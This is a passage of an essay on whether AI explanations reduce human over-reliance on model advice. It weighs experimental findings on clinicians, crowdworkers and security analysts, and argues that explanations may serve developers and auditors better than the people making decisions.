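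An explanation should help most when it makes the answer much quicker to check than to work out. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A heatmap over a lung scan mostly doesn't, because the doctor still has to read the scan. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) starts from the same idea. It examines when people will make the effort to verify an answer, and finds that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions.

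In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the model's preferred answer improved people's accuracy by 5% on the book reviews that the model had got wrong, but reduced it on the model's errors in the other two tasks. Most people could see the model's mistakes on these reviews without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the model less.

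On this account, a security analyst could gain more than a doctor from the right kind of explanation. If an alarm shows the login and address that triggered it, she can look both up in the logs, but if it lists 20 weighted features of the traffic, she can't check much without redoing the investigation. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and it would need to be tested in a trial with working analysts.

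### Better explanations and less hurried users

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations on people in a hurry. A typical participant works through a few dozen cases in one session, with no practice and nothing at stake. Cau and Spano (2025) also point out, in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, that researchers have studied explanations that list or highlight features more than other styles.

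Several results support this reply. In the apartment experiments, small changes to the procedure removed the harm. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw only a diagnosis, though the exact cause is unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, the paid online workers who take part in many of these studies, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues that experts have more to gain because they can check an explanation against their own knowledge and overrule the model when the two conflict.

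Other results count against it. Bansal and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each correct answer and, on the review tasks, told them after each review whether they had been right. Explanations that a person had written or selected still did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the participants were clinicians doing a familiar task. Better explanations may well exist, but a law that requires explanations now will mostly produce the kinds that researchers have already tested.

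### Explanations for developers and auditors

Defenders of explanations can also concede part of the objection. Explanations may be better suited to the people who build and inspect models, while the person making the decision may need something simpler, such as a reliable confidence score or a warning that a case is unusual.

Developers have an advantage over clinicians because they can compare hundreds of explanations and test a suspicion by changing the input. They also need to find a fault only once. If heatmaps help clinicians catch an age bias in one case out of five, the other four patients still get bad advice, but a developer who notices that the heatmaps highlight bones can withdraw the model for everyone.

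The best evidence that explanations help comes from cases where people used them to repair a model, such as the attack detectors in Santa Barbara and the text classifier that volunteers improved by deleting irrelevant words. In both cases, a test on new data showed whether the repair had worked. Doctors have no such test when they decide whether to accept a single piece of a model's advice.

Still, people who inspect a faulty model may not reject it, as the blinded study of unwarned reviewers showed. No experiment here gave the same explanations to both clinicians with a few minutes and developers with a few weeks, so the case for developers rests on comparing studies with different models, tasks and measures of success.
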